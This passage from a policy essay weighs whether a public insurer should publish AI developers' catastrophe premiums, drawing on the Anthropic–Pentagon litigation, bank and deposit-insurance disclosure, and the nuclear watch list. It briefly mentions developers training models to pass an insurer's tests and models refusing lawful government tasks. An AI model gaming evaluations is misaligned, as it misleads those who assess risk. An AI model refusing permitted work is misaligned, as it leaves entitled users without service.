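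It might still carry over indirectly, if financial trouble made a developer less careful. Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release that tests show needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A developer already losing customers would find such a delay harder to accept. Anthropic also says it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its computing commitments.

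Even a modest loss of sales hurts a developer with fixed commitments. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of revenue and already owes $14 billion for computing. That leaves $6 billion for everything else, including $400 million for safety.

| Fall in sales | Lost revenue | Share of the flexible $6 billion | Cut to safety if managers cut everything equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | 3% | $13 million |
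| 10% | $2 billion | 33% | $133 million |
| 20% | $4 billion | 67% | $267 million |

A developer close to bankruptcy would also have less to lose. Its owners might be tempted to rush a release if doing so could save the company and the public would bear most of the cost of a disaster.

Publishing a high premium could drive away customers, and the lost revenue could lead a developer to cut spending on safety. This is a serious objection to publication if the developer loses a tenth of its sales, but not if it loses a hundredth. Managers can also choose what to cut, and cutting safety spending would be foolish if better safeguards would lower the premium and bring customers back. But if the insurer based the premium only on the size of the training run, publication would reduce the developer's sales without giving it a reason to be more careful.

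There is little evidence on what leading AI developers would do in this position, because their revenues have been growing so quickly.

### When the label costs more than the charge

Publishing premiums could penalize a riskier developer much more than the insurer intended. Suppose two developers each have $20 billion of revenue, and the insurer charges the riskier one $50 million a year more. If publishing the rates led that developer to lose 1 percent of its sales, it would lose $200 million of revenue, four times the difference in premiums. Even a 0.25 percent loss of sales would equal the difference.

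Lost revenue slightly overstates the damage, because the developer no longer has to serve those customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15 percent of its revenue. At that ratio, the developer in the example would save $30 million, leaving a net loss of $170 million. Escaping the bad rate would be worth $220 million a year if rates were public, but only $50 million if they were secret.

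That changes what the developer would be willing to do to lower its rate. Suppose better safeguards would cost $150 million a year and certainly earn the lower rate. The developer could instead spend $30 million on lawyers, lobbyists and training its models to do well on the insurer's particular tests, though this might fail.

| Net gain in a year | Secret rate | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | −$100 million | +$70 million |
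| Campaign with a 40% chance of success | −$10 million | +$58 million |
| Campaign with a 60% chance of success | $0 | +$102 million |

If the rate is secret, the developer has no financial reason to improve its safeguards or to campaign for a lower rate. If the rate is public, both become worthwhile, and campaigning is the better choice once its chance of success exceeds about 45 percent. Publication therefore helps only if the insurer's assessment is hard to game and its officials are hard to pressure. Rivals would also have reason to pressure them, since they would gain many of the sales the developer lost.

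Differences between developers' rates matter more than how high the rates are. If every leading developer paid the same high premium, customers would have no safer one to switch to, and being labelled risky might lose a developer very little business.

The 1 percent in this example is invented, and there seems to be no measured figure to replace it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index would be the obvious test, but there appears to be no published estimate of how markets or customers responded to its grades. Little could have been learned from share prices in 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares and Google and Meta earned most of their money from advertising.

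### The nuclear watch list

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once had something closer to a published risk label, a watch list of troubled nuclear plants. It issued the first list in October 1986 and the last in July 1998, according to the commission's *Senior Managers Review Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1999). Senior officials met about twice a year to decide which plants needed extra monitoring, then announced their decisions at a public meeting. In January 1997 the list held 14 of the country's roughly 110 reactors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter nuclear regulation.

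The trade publication NEI Magazine reported that utilities hated the list because the bad publicity often pushed down their share prices. It gave no figures, and estimates of the effect on share prices or borrowing costs are hard to find.

The closest measurement concerns equipment failures. *Stock Market Reaction to Nuclear Reactor Failures* (Rothwell, 1989) compared the shares of utilities whose reactors shut down automatically between 1978 and 1985 with those of other nuclear utilities. Two trading days after a shutdown, the owner's daily return fell by 0.24 percent, and four trading days later it rose by the same amount. A company worth $5 billion would lose $12 million and then recover it. Investors apparently corrected their first reaction as they learned more. They might have reacted more strongly to the watch list, which signaled officials' lasting doubts about how a utility ran its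 plant.

Neither source helps much with lost sales, which could be the largest cost for an AI developer, because many utilities were local monopolies.

Some utilities didn't want official praise either. The commission used to send letters to plants with superior records. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process*, reported that several owners thought the letters could hurt their finances and public image, because outsiders would notice which plants had no letter or had lost one. Everyone who commented on the question wanted the commission to stop sending them. This resembles the unraveling problem with bank ratings. It also suggests safe AI developers might support publication less eagerly than expected, since a good rate this year creates the risk of a public downgrade next year.

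The commission's stated reason for dropping the list was effectiveness, not share prices. Travers, its top staff official, argued that a new system of performance indicators and inspections would better focus attention on weak plants. The commission had also hired the consulting firm Arthur Andersen to review its decisions from 1992 to 1996. The consultants thought the listed plants belonged on the list, but found that officials had sometimes been slow to act and had treated plants with apparently similar records differently, according to a transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Analysis of Quantifying Plant Watch List Indicators* (1997). Congress's audit office noted that ten unlisted plants had indicators similar to those of listed ones, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013). A senator's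 threat to cut the commission's budget also contributed to the change.

The officials may have been slow because, like the examiner in the earlier example of a bank with mostly uninsured deposits, they feared a mistaken public downgrade. But officials can be slow for many other reasons, and the commission's staff admitted that they had no independent way to tell which plants should have been on the list.

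The commission kept making its assessments public. In May 1999 it named three plants that needed attention from its top officials and two that needed attention from its regional offices. It later began publishing color-coded inspection findings. An AI insurer could similarly publish the measurements behind its rates, so that outsiders could more easily spot similar developers with different rates.

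### Secret premiums and securities law

If the insurer kept its rates secret instead, a listed developer would face a conflict between the secrecy rules and securities law. Securities law requires companies to disclose certain material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A $50 million premium is a trivial expense for a company with $20 billion of revenue, but investors might care a great deal that the government privately considers the company the riskiest in its industry.

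Listed banks already face this problem. They generally report the facts behind a rating and its consequences, such as bad loans or an abandoned merger, without mentioning the rating itself. They don't have to disclose everything that investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can use the main antifraud rule to sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not over pure silence. The law on new share offerings also lets investors sue if a company's registration statement omits a material fact that the rules required it to include.

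Half-truths are the greater danger for a company with a confidential bad grade. In 2023, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $1 billion to settle claims that it had misled shareholders about its progress in satisfying regulators, after a congressional report revealed some of the regulators' private criticism. An AI developer whose confidential premium was the highest could face a similar lawsuit if it told investors that its safeguards were the best in the industry. Because it could not reveal its rate to correct that impression, its lawyers would probably advise it to say less about safety.

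The banks' solution would also work less well for AI developers because they publish no safety information as standardized as a bank's accounts. If the premium depended on classified tests, a developer also could not disclose the underlying facts.

Secrecy would also create a problem for staff. An employee who knew the company's premium was about to double might be unable to sell shares lawfully until the information became public, which might never happen under a secret system.

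Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of what a developer would tell investors if it could. Its risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, can cover. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. According to Sellers, Anthropic also disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

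Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought investors should know about official actions that might drive customers away, and a public insurer's decision to charge its highest rate would be one. This is only modest evidence that the rate would be legally material, because companies list remote risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

A premium would also add information about the risks to people other than investors, which are the risks a public insurer would price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little about them. A law that made the premium secret would therefore have to state whether a developer may, or must, reveal it when securities law would otherwise require disclosure. Without such a rule, the insurer could penalize a developer for revealing its rate, or investors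 could sue the developer for concealing it.

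## Political uses of an official risk label

An insurer sets a premium to cover the losses it expects. When a public insurer publishes its rates, it also shows which companies the government considers more dangerous, and others can use that information for purposes unrelated to insurance. A rival can quote the rate to customers, a legislator can cite it in support of a bill, and an agency can give it as a reason not to buy the company's products. A foreign government that wants to keep out an American developer can cite the U.S. government's own rate as justification.

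In 2026 the US government publicly labeled one AI developer a national security risk, and two courts examined how it had done so.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In fall 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed account of what happened next. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply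 Claude without the restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth orders the designation and tells military contractors to end all business with the company. |
| March 3 | Hegseth makes the formal designation under two separate statutes. |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California over one statute and in Washington over the other. |
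| March 26 | The California judge temporarily blocks the February orders and the designation under the first statute. |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the designation under the second statute. |
| August 27 | The California judge rules for Anthropic on almost every claim. |
| September 25 | The Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

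The "supply-chain risk" designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reports that it more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

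Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press. Judge Rita Lin, in California, concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

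The Washington court interpreted the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, much more broadly. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority did not require hostile intent, so a company could be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being ready to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

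The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is more reasonable than the fear of sabotage, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. A commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier "reserves control" over lawful uses. These concerns are a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but they don't explain why contractors should have to end even their civilian business with Anthropic.

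Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Judge Lin's ruling rejected the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so Michael insisted in September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided yet.

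### Losses and support

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters, but the evidence in the California case is more modest. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The figure of "multiple billions" was a forecast of the revenue Anthropic would lose in 2026 if the full ban took effect.

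Judge Lin blocked the full ban after only a month, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. She gave little weight to growth after the injunction, since the injunction was protecting the company. That reasoning is fair for the ban, but the designation under the 2018 law was in force throughout, so a narrower official label evidently did not stop the company from growing quickly.

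The dispute also brought Anthropic some unusual allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. These briefs suggest that a risk label can win a company sympathy if people see the label as a punishment, though the briefs are poor evidence of wider public opinion.

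The comparison with insurance is limited because the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic came from a dispute over terms of use, and nobody at the Pentagon had estimated the probability or cost of a disaster. An insurer might have charged Anthropic a lower premium for the same restrictions that led to the label, since a developer that keeps its model out of autonomous weapons has removed one way of causing a catastrophe.

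### MetLife and the "systemically important" label

Regulators gave the insurance company MetLife a risk label after a long study, and that label also ended up in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company if its distress could threaten the US financial system. Designated companies, commonly called systemically important, come under Federal Reserve supervision and face stricter rules, including capital requirements.

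The council designated MetLife in December 2014. The designation meant that MetLife's failure could do great damage, not that it was likely. Some investors might have found the label reassuring, because a government is reluctant to let such a company collapse. But MetLife considered the label a burden and sued the following month.

Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down MetLife's designation in March 2016. The council had promised in its published guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences, without admitting the change in approach. It also failed to estimate properly how much other firms would lose and refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

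An AI developer could make these same arguments against a premium, saying that the insurer had departed from its own method, had little evidence for its estimate, or had ignored the harm from publishing the rate. An AI insurer would find the complaint about evidence especially hard to answer, because it would have no record of past catastrophes. Courts might allow more leeway in setting a price than in making a designation that subjects a company to a new regulator. Even so, publishing rates would make more lawsuits worthwhile, because a developer gains more from overturning a bad rate if its customers can see it.

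Politics played a larger role after the ruling. The government appealed, but a new administration took office before the appeals court ruled, and the parties ended the case in January 2018. In 2019 the council changed its guidance to require an assessment of both the likelihood of distress and the costs of designation. In 2023, under another administration, it removed those requirements. The statute had not changed in either respect, so a company's chance of being designated depended partly on who held office.

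### Favored and disfavored companies

Officials might press a public insurer to be lenient with a developer they like or depend on. The government is a large customer for AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the following month the company announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. A department that has built its systems around one developer's models would be embarrassed if the insurer gave that developer the worst rate in the industry, and would have a strong reason to ask the insurer to reconsider.

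Publicity can discourage the insurer from doing favors for some developers, because rivals would notice and protest, but only if they can see why the rates differ. If the insurer published only the rates, it could defend almost any favor as a matter of judgment.

Secrecy doesn't prevent favors either. In 1987 five US senators met privately with federal regulators who were conducting a confidential examination of Lincoln Savings, a California savings institution. Its owner, Charles Keating, had donated or raised about $1.3 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. Regulators in Washington later took the case away from the examiners who wanted to act, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989, when its failure cost the government roughly $3 billion. How much the senators contributed to the delay is disputed, but depositors and competitors couldn't have known about the meetings at the time.

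An official could also use a high rate to punish a developer. An insurer has to use a formula, which is much harder to manipulate than a one-off designation, but a formula for AI risk would leave a lot to judgment. A hostile official would only need to influence those judgments. Even the FDIC, with decades of bank failures to learn from, keeps some discretion over large banks' scores.

Publicity makes this kind of punishment more powerful. Judge Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic when it announced the company's punishment on social media before the formal process had begun. An official could not make a public example of a company by secretly raising its premium, so secrecy would remove part of the motive for this kind of punishment.

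But confidentiality would also make abuse harder to prove. Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued, and Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that it received the formal determination under the 2018 law on March 19, more than two weeks after the date on the document. If the Pentagon had instead persuaded an insurer to double a confidential premium, rivals and journalists would not have seen the increase. Anthropic could not legally have complained about it in public under rules like Canada's, which forbid a bank to disclose its premium.

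The Supreme Court has also considered whether officials may privately pressure insurers, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which Judge Lin cites. The gun-rights group alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The court held unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. An AI developer punished through its premium could bring a similar claim, but it would first have to find out what officials had told the insurer.

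### Pressure for a single rate

Developers with high premiums have a reason to lobby for a single rate. Publishing the premiums would give them allies, because even a developer with a fairly low premium might lose customers to one with a lower premium.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer needs $600 million a year from six developers. It can charge them according to risk or charge each $100 million. Publishing the risk-based rates would lead some customers to move to the two safest developers, and charging a single rate would prevent this.

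| Developer | Risk-based premium | Profit won or lost through publication | Gain from a single rate, if rates would otherwise be secret | Gain from a single rate, if rates would otherwise be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +120 | −60 | −180 |
| B | 60 | +40 | −40 | −80 |
| C | 80 | −30 | −20 | +10 |
| D | 100 | −30 | 0 | +30 |
| E | 140 | −40 | +40 | +80 |
| F | 180 | −60 | +80 | +140 |

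Only E and F want a single rate if rates are secret, but C and D also want one if rates are public, even though C would pay a higher premium under it. Four of the six developers could then present a single rate to Congress as the industry's view.

But A and B would fight back. Together they stand to lose $260 million a year, the same amount the other four would gain, so there is no reason to assume the four would outspend them. Their main weakness is that, like the nuclear plant owners who did not want official praise, they might fear a later public downgrade and accept a single rate as protection against it.

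Officials might also prefer a single rate, since nobody could then accuse them of favoritism. But developers could no longer lower their premiums by improving their safeguards.

Publication is only one source of this pressure. The FDIC's premiums were confidential even in the years when the law let nearly all banks pay nothing. Still, secrecy would give C and D one less reason to join the campaign.

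### Demands for a ban

If the government publicly ranks one developer as the riskiest, someone will ask why it is still allowed to operate, or why the government buys from it. The February order against Anthropic shows how quickly agencies can act. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. Within a few days, State Department officials had instructions to cancel "everything with Anthropic", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to use the model.

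These agencies were obeying the president, and a premium by itself would not require anyone to act. But private companies reacted to the orders more broadly than the law required. The statute at issue in California covers only sensitive national security systems, and the government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. By then, several law firms had suggested that contractors reconsider their ties to the company.

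A government can sensibly avoid a dangerous supplier. But a high premium may reflect size or capability, so an agency that rejected the developer with the highest premium might end up with one whose safeguards were worse. Also, if a rule against buying from the riskiest developer excluded F in the example above, E would become the riskiest and be excluded next. A rule based on a fixed level of risk would avoid this and let the government buy from all six if all were safe enough.

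The government's need for a developer's products may limit such bans, so a less useful developer would have less protection. In April, while the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, the White House and Anthropic were discussing how they might work together on the company's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly already using it.

A ban would also undermine the insurance. A premium is supposed to let a company operate while paying for the risk it creates. If officials at the insurer knew that the top rate would lead to a ban, they would hesitate to charge it, much as an examiner might hesitate to downgrade a bank publicly if that could start a run.

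### Independence, criteria and appeals

The Pentagon's risk assessment came from Michael while he was negotiating Anthropic's contract. On March 2 he described the company as an unacceptable threat, and on March 4 he emailed its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. The department's regulations required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin held that the department had broken this rule, but only after the department had acted.

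A public insurer would need stronger protection than that. Congress could give it its own staff, fund it from premiums instead of yearly appropriations, and bar agencies that buy AI from taking part in its decisions. An agency negotiating with a developer then could not also assess that developer's risk. Making the insurer independent of the government's information would be harder, because the most useful tests of dangerous capabilities may be classified and run by agencies that are also customers.

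Clearly stated criteria would help courts as well as developers. MetLife won largely because the council had published a method and then departed from it. Both statutes in Anthropic's case describe supply-chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", yet judges disagreed about whether a supplier needs bad intent. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals court's reading exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A premium statute could avoid part of this problem by limiting the insurer to the likelihood and size of insured losses and barring it from considering a developer's public statements or refusal of a government contract. Criteria in a statute would also be harder for a new administration to change than the council's guidance was.

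The Constitution may already require some kind of hearing. Under the stigma-plus test, the government must ordinarily give a company a chance to respond if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court held that people were entitled to a hearing before officials posted notices naming them as excessive drinkers and barring others from selling them alcohol. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court applied the test to Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", and held that Hesai should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it.

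A published premium would probably meet this test if a high rate also made a developer ineligible for government contracts. If it only damaged the developer's reputation, the developer's case would be weaker, though it could still argue that the higher charge deprived it of property. A secret premium would not publicly damage the developer's reputation, so the developer would have only the property argument. A statute could settle the matter by giving every developer the right to a hearing.

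The speed of a court challenge matters as much as the right to bring one. MetLife waited 15 months for a ruling and almost two years more for the appeal to end. If an AI insurer set rates every year, or for every training run, a court might not rule on a rate until it had expired. A developer may also have to carry the label while it waits. In April the Washington court found that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but left the designation in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Hesai won its argument about procedure, but the court left the company's label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

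Refunding an overcharge after a successful appeal won't bring back customers the developer lost because of the rate, so developers should be able to see the evidence and challenge a rate before the insurer publishes it. A separate panel could hear the challenge within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the developer paid the disputed premium.

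## Publishing part of the information

A public insurer could tell outsiders something about its rates without publishing each AI developer's rate. Bank supervisors and deposit insurers already do this in several ways, and AI testers have tried another. An insurer could publish:

- its formula, but not the confidential inputs
- the number of firms in each tier, without names
- what each firm must do because of its grade, but not the grade
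- named results after a delay
- individual results under code names

Some of these work well for an industry of several hundred firms. But there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, about as many as signed the White House accord, and anonymity is hard to keep in a group that small.

### The formula without the inputs

The FDIC and its Canadian counterpart both publish their premium formulas. The main reason to publish, according to IADI's *Evaluation of Differential Premium Systems for Deposit Insurance* (2020), is that banks won't know how to lower their premiums by reducing risk if they can't tell how the insurer measures it. But banks can also game a formula they know, for example by making their accounts look better just before the insurer checks them. IADI suggests using averages over the whole assessment period to prevent this.

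Publishing averages would not stop an AI developer from training its models to pass known tests. An insurer could instead publish which abilities it tests and how much each one counts, but keep the test questions secret.

An AI insurer could also ask for criticism of its formula before using it. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) left large banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that take public comments into account. The insurer would need comments even more because developers have most of the expertise, though they would presumably favor whatever lowered their own premiums.

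A published formula constrains officials only as far as they follow it. Oprica and Bobeică (2026) found in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* that euro area supervisors change the weights of a bank's component scores to reflect qualitative information. Officials rating AI developers could easily do the same, because so much of the assessment would depend on judgment.

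### Korea's tier counts

South Korea's deposit insurer (KDIC) sorts the banks, insurance companies, securities firms and savings banks it covers into seven tiers: three with a discount, one at the standard rate and three with a surcharge. KDIC's *What's New* page dates its latest results to June 15, 2026. Kim's *Differential assessment ratings and deposit insurance premium rates for fiscal year 2025* gives the counts for that year.

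| Tiers | Institutions | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 59 | +17 |
| Standard | 126 | Not reported |
| Surcharge | 84 | −16 |

Individual firms' rates are secret. Article 30-2 of the Depositor Protection Act, in KLRI's English translation, forbids insured firms and their current and former staff from advertising the firm's rate or revealing it to outsiders. A presidential decree can make exceptions to protect depositors. A firm that disagrees with its rate has 30 days to object.

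The public can still learn from the counts. According to Kim, fewer savings banks paid a surcharge because the sector had dealt with bad property loans and more of its banks had returned to profit. Fewer banks earned a discount, partly because weak domestic demand had hurt loan quality. If the number of surcharges kept falling while more firms failed, critics could reasonably ask whether the insurer had become too lenient.

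But counts also depend on where the insurer draws the lines between tiers. Canada's insurer aims to have 80 percent of its members in the best two categories in normal times, according to IADI. In October 2019, all but three of its 86 members were in those categories. That might mean Canadian banks were very safe, or that the thresholds were generous.

The price difference that Korea keeps secret is small. The largest discount or surcharge is 10 percent of the standard rate for the firm's sector. Money Today (2026) gives a standard rate of 8 basis points (0.08 percent) for banks, so a bank in the best tier pays 7.2 basis points and one in the worst pays 8.8. Publishing the tiers could easily cost a bank in the worst tier more than its surcharge does.

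The Korean insurer has also praised firms in public. Song, in *Forecast*, reports that it gave plaques to ten companies. It chose them separately from their grades, considering how much their assessments had improved and how well they could manage potential risks. A firm could therefore win a plaque and still pay a surcharge. This would be harder to copy with six AI developers, because customers would ask why the other developers had not won.

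### Publishing the requirement but not the grade

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks and gives each one a confidential score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). It also sets a Pillar 2 requirement for each bank, which is the capital it must hold above the minimum that applies to all of them. In January 2020, the ECB began publishing these requirements for each bank by name.

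According to the ECB (2020), 108 of 109 banks agreed to publish their individual capital requirements a year before EU rules would have made them do so. Central Banking's *ECB reveals large banks' individual capital requirements* says the other bank did not consent. Agence Europe's *ECB sets out additional capital requirements for large banking groups* reported that the requirements ranged from 0.75 percent for a French mortgage refinancing company to 3.5 percent for Ulster Bank.

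The United States publishes a similar figure, the stress capital buffer. This is extra capital that a large bank must hold, based partly on how much it would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks by name. Fourteen have the minimum buffer of 2.5 percent, two of them only because they have not yet received a buffer based on a stress test. Deutsche Bank's US company DB USA has by far the largest, at 11.5 percent.

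The Fed also shows how it arrives at each bank's total. Three large banks have almost the same total for different reasons:

| Percent | Common minimum | Stress capital buffer | Surcharge for global importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 11.6 |
| Morgan Stanley | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 |

JPMorgan has the smallest possible stress buffer and the largest surcharge on the list. Readers can see that its total is high because of its importance to the financial system, not because it did badly in the stress test. An AI insurer could split its premiums in the same way, with one part for how much harm a developer's models could do and another for weak safeguards. Customers would then be less likely to think a developer was careless when its premium was high because its models were powerful. But publishing both parts would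 reveal more about the developer than publishing only the total.

### Why banks and supervisors accept this

Investors need to know a bank's capital requirement because it affects what they will be paid. A bank that falls below its Pillar 2 requirement can face limits on dividends and other payouts, according to GlobalCapital's *Enria is right*. The ECB defended publication by arguing that investors should know what would trigger action by supervisors, since they now have to absorb a failing bank's losses before governments step in.

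Securities law also favors disclosure. A study described by the European Parliamentary Research Service warned that customers and trading partners might react badly if supervisory results were published. It still concluded that when a bank has listed securities, its extra capital requirements are inside information and should be public.

I suspect another reason is that a capital requirement comes with a remedy.

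A bank with a worse score has to hold more capital, which makes it safer, while a higher premium only takes money from the firm. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a capital requirement would be a duty to hold larger financial reserves or pass an outside security review before each release. Publishing that duty would tell customers about the problem and what the developer has to do about it.

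The figures also tend not to surprise anyone. The ECB (2026) announced in November that it would keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027.

Most of the evidence on market reactions concerns stress test results, not the requirements based on them. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied the 2009 test of the 19 largest US banks. Before the results came out, investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Afterwards, shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found unusually large share price movements and heavier trading around later disclosures, especially for riskier banks.

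The results therefore contained new information, yet their disclosure in 2009 did not set off runs on the tested banks. The Treasury had promised capital to any of them that could not raise it privately, so the absence of runs is weak evidence about how disclosure would affect a company without such a promise.

### What a requirement gives away

A published requirement can partly reveal the secret score behind it. In its 2019 results, the ECB reported that capital requirements and guidance rose consistently as scores got worse, so Ulster Bank's 3.5 percent requirement suggested a poor score. Banks in the middle are harder to tell apart. For 2026, the middle half have Pillar 2 requirements between 1.1 and 1.4 percent in the highest-quality capital, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*.

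Investors can also work out figures that supervisors don't publish. In 2016 the ECB split its Pillar 2 demands into a binding requirement and non-binding guidance. GlobalCapital's *Pillar 2* pointed out that the guidance for UniCredit and KBC seemed to equal the previous year's Pillar 2 figure minus the new requirement. For example, if the old figure was 2.5 percent and the new requirement was 1.75 percent, the guidance would be 0.75 percent. GlobalCapital also expected each bank that published its guidance to increase the pressure on the others to do the same, much as in the unraveling argument.

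Banks advertise good news when they are allowed to. After the ECB cut Commerzbank's Pillar 2 requirement by 10 basis points, the bank said the change "reflects the confidence of the supervisory authorities in our business model", according to RTTNews' *Commerzbank Shares ECB's Bank-Specific Capital Requirements For 2026*. Korean law would forbid a bank from making a similar statement about a lower premium.

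### Publishing names after a delay

The Fed names discount window borrowers after about two years, when the news is unlikely to start a run. A delay works less well for grades, because a bank's old grade is often still its current one. In the ECB's 2025 results, three-quarters of banks had the same score as the year before. Even if changes were independent from year to year, at least 56 percent of banks would keep their score for two years (0.75 × 0.75).

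Delaying publication of the scores protects the worst banks least. Every bank that scored a 4 in 2024 scored a 4 again in 2025, so anyone who saw the 2024 scores a year late would have known which banks were still in the worst category.

AI premiums might change faster, since a developer will probably have replaced its models within two years. An old rate would be a poor guide to the current models, though it might still reflect how the company is run. Old rates would be most useful to researchers, who could check them against later incidents. An insurer with no data on past catastrophes would badly need that check. Old rates could also expose favoritism, but perhaps only after the officials responsible had left.

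### When a total identifies a company

Anonymity can fail even if nobody leaks anything. As noted earlier, the total assets the FDIC publishes for problem banks would reveal when a very large bank joined the list. Klein, writing for Brookings, adds that this is true of many banks outside the ten largest. Only one bank had between $80 billion and $90 billion in assets at the time, and there were enough banks of similar size to conceal which one had been added only below about $50 billion. Klein also expects that after a jump in the total, banks not on the list might have to reaffirm their strength, which would expose the one that could not.

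The ECB takes some care to avoid this. In a chart of scores by type of bank, it merged two groups of lenders "to preserve statistical confidentiality". But readers can still work out some small numbers from its percentages. Of the banks that scored a 2 in 2024, 6.7 percent improved, 73.3 percent stayed the same and 20 percent got worse. The smallest group that fits these figures is 15 banks, of which one improved, 11 stayed the same and three got worse.

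With six AI developers, the numbers are small from the start. Imagine that an insurer announces two developers in its low-risk tier, three in the middle and one at the top, without naming any. Outsiders who know nothing else would give each developer a 1 in 6 chance of being the riskiest. The odds change as developers show that they are not in the top tier:

| Developers that have cleared themselves | Chance that each remaining developer is in the top tier |
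|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |
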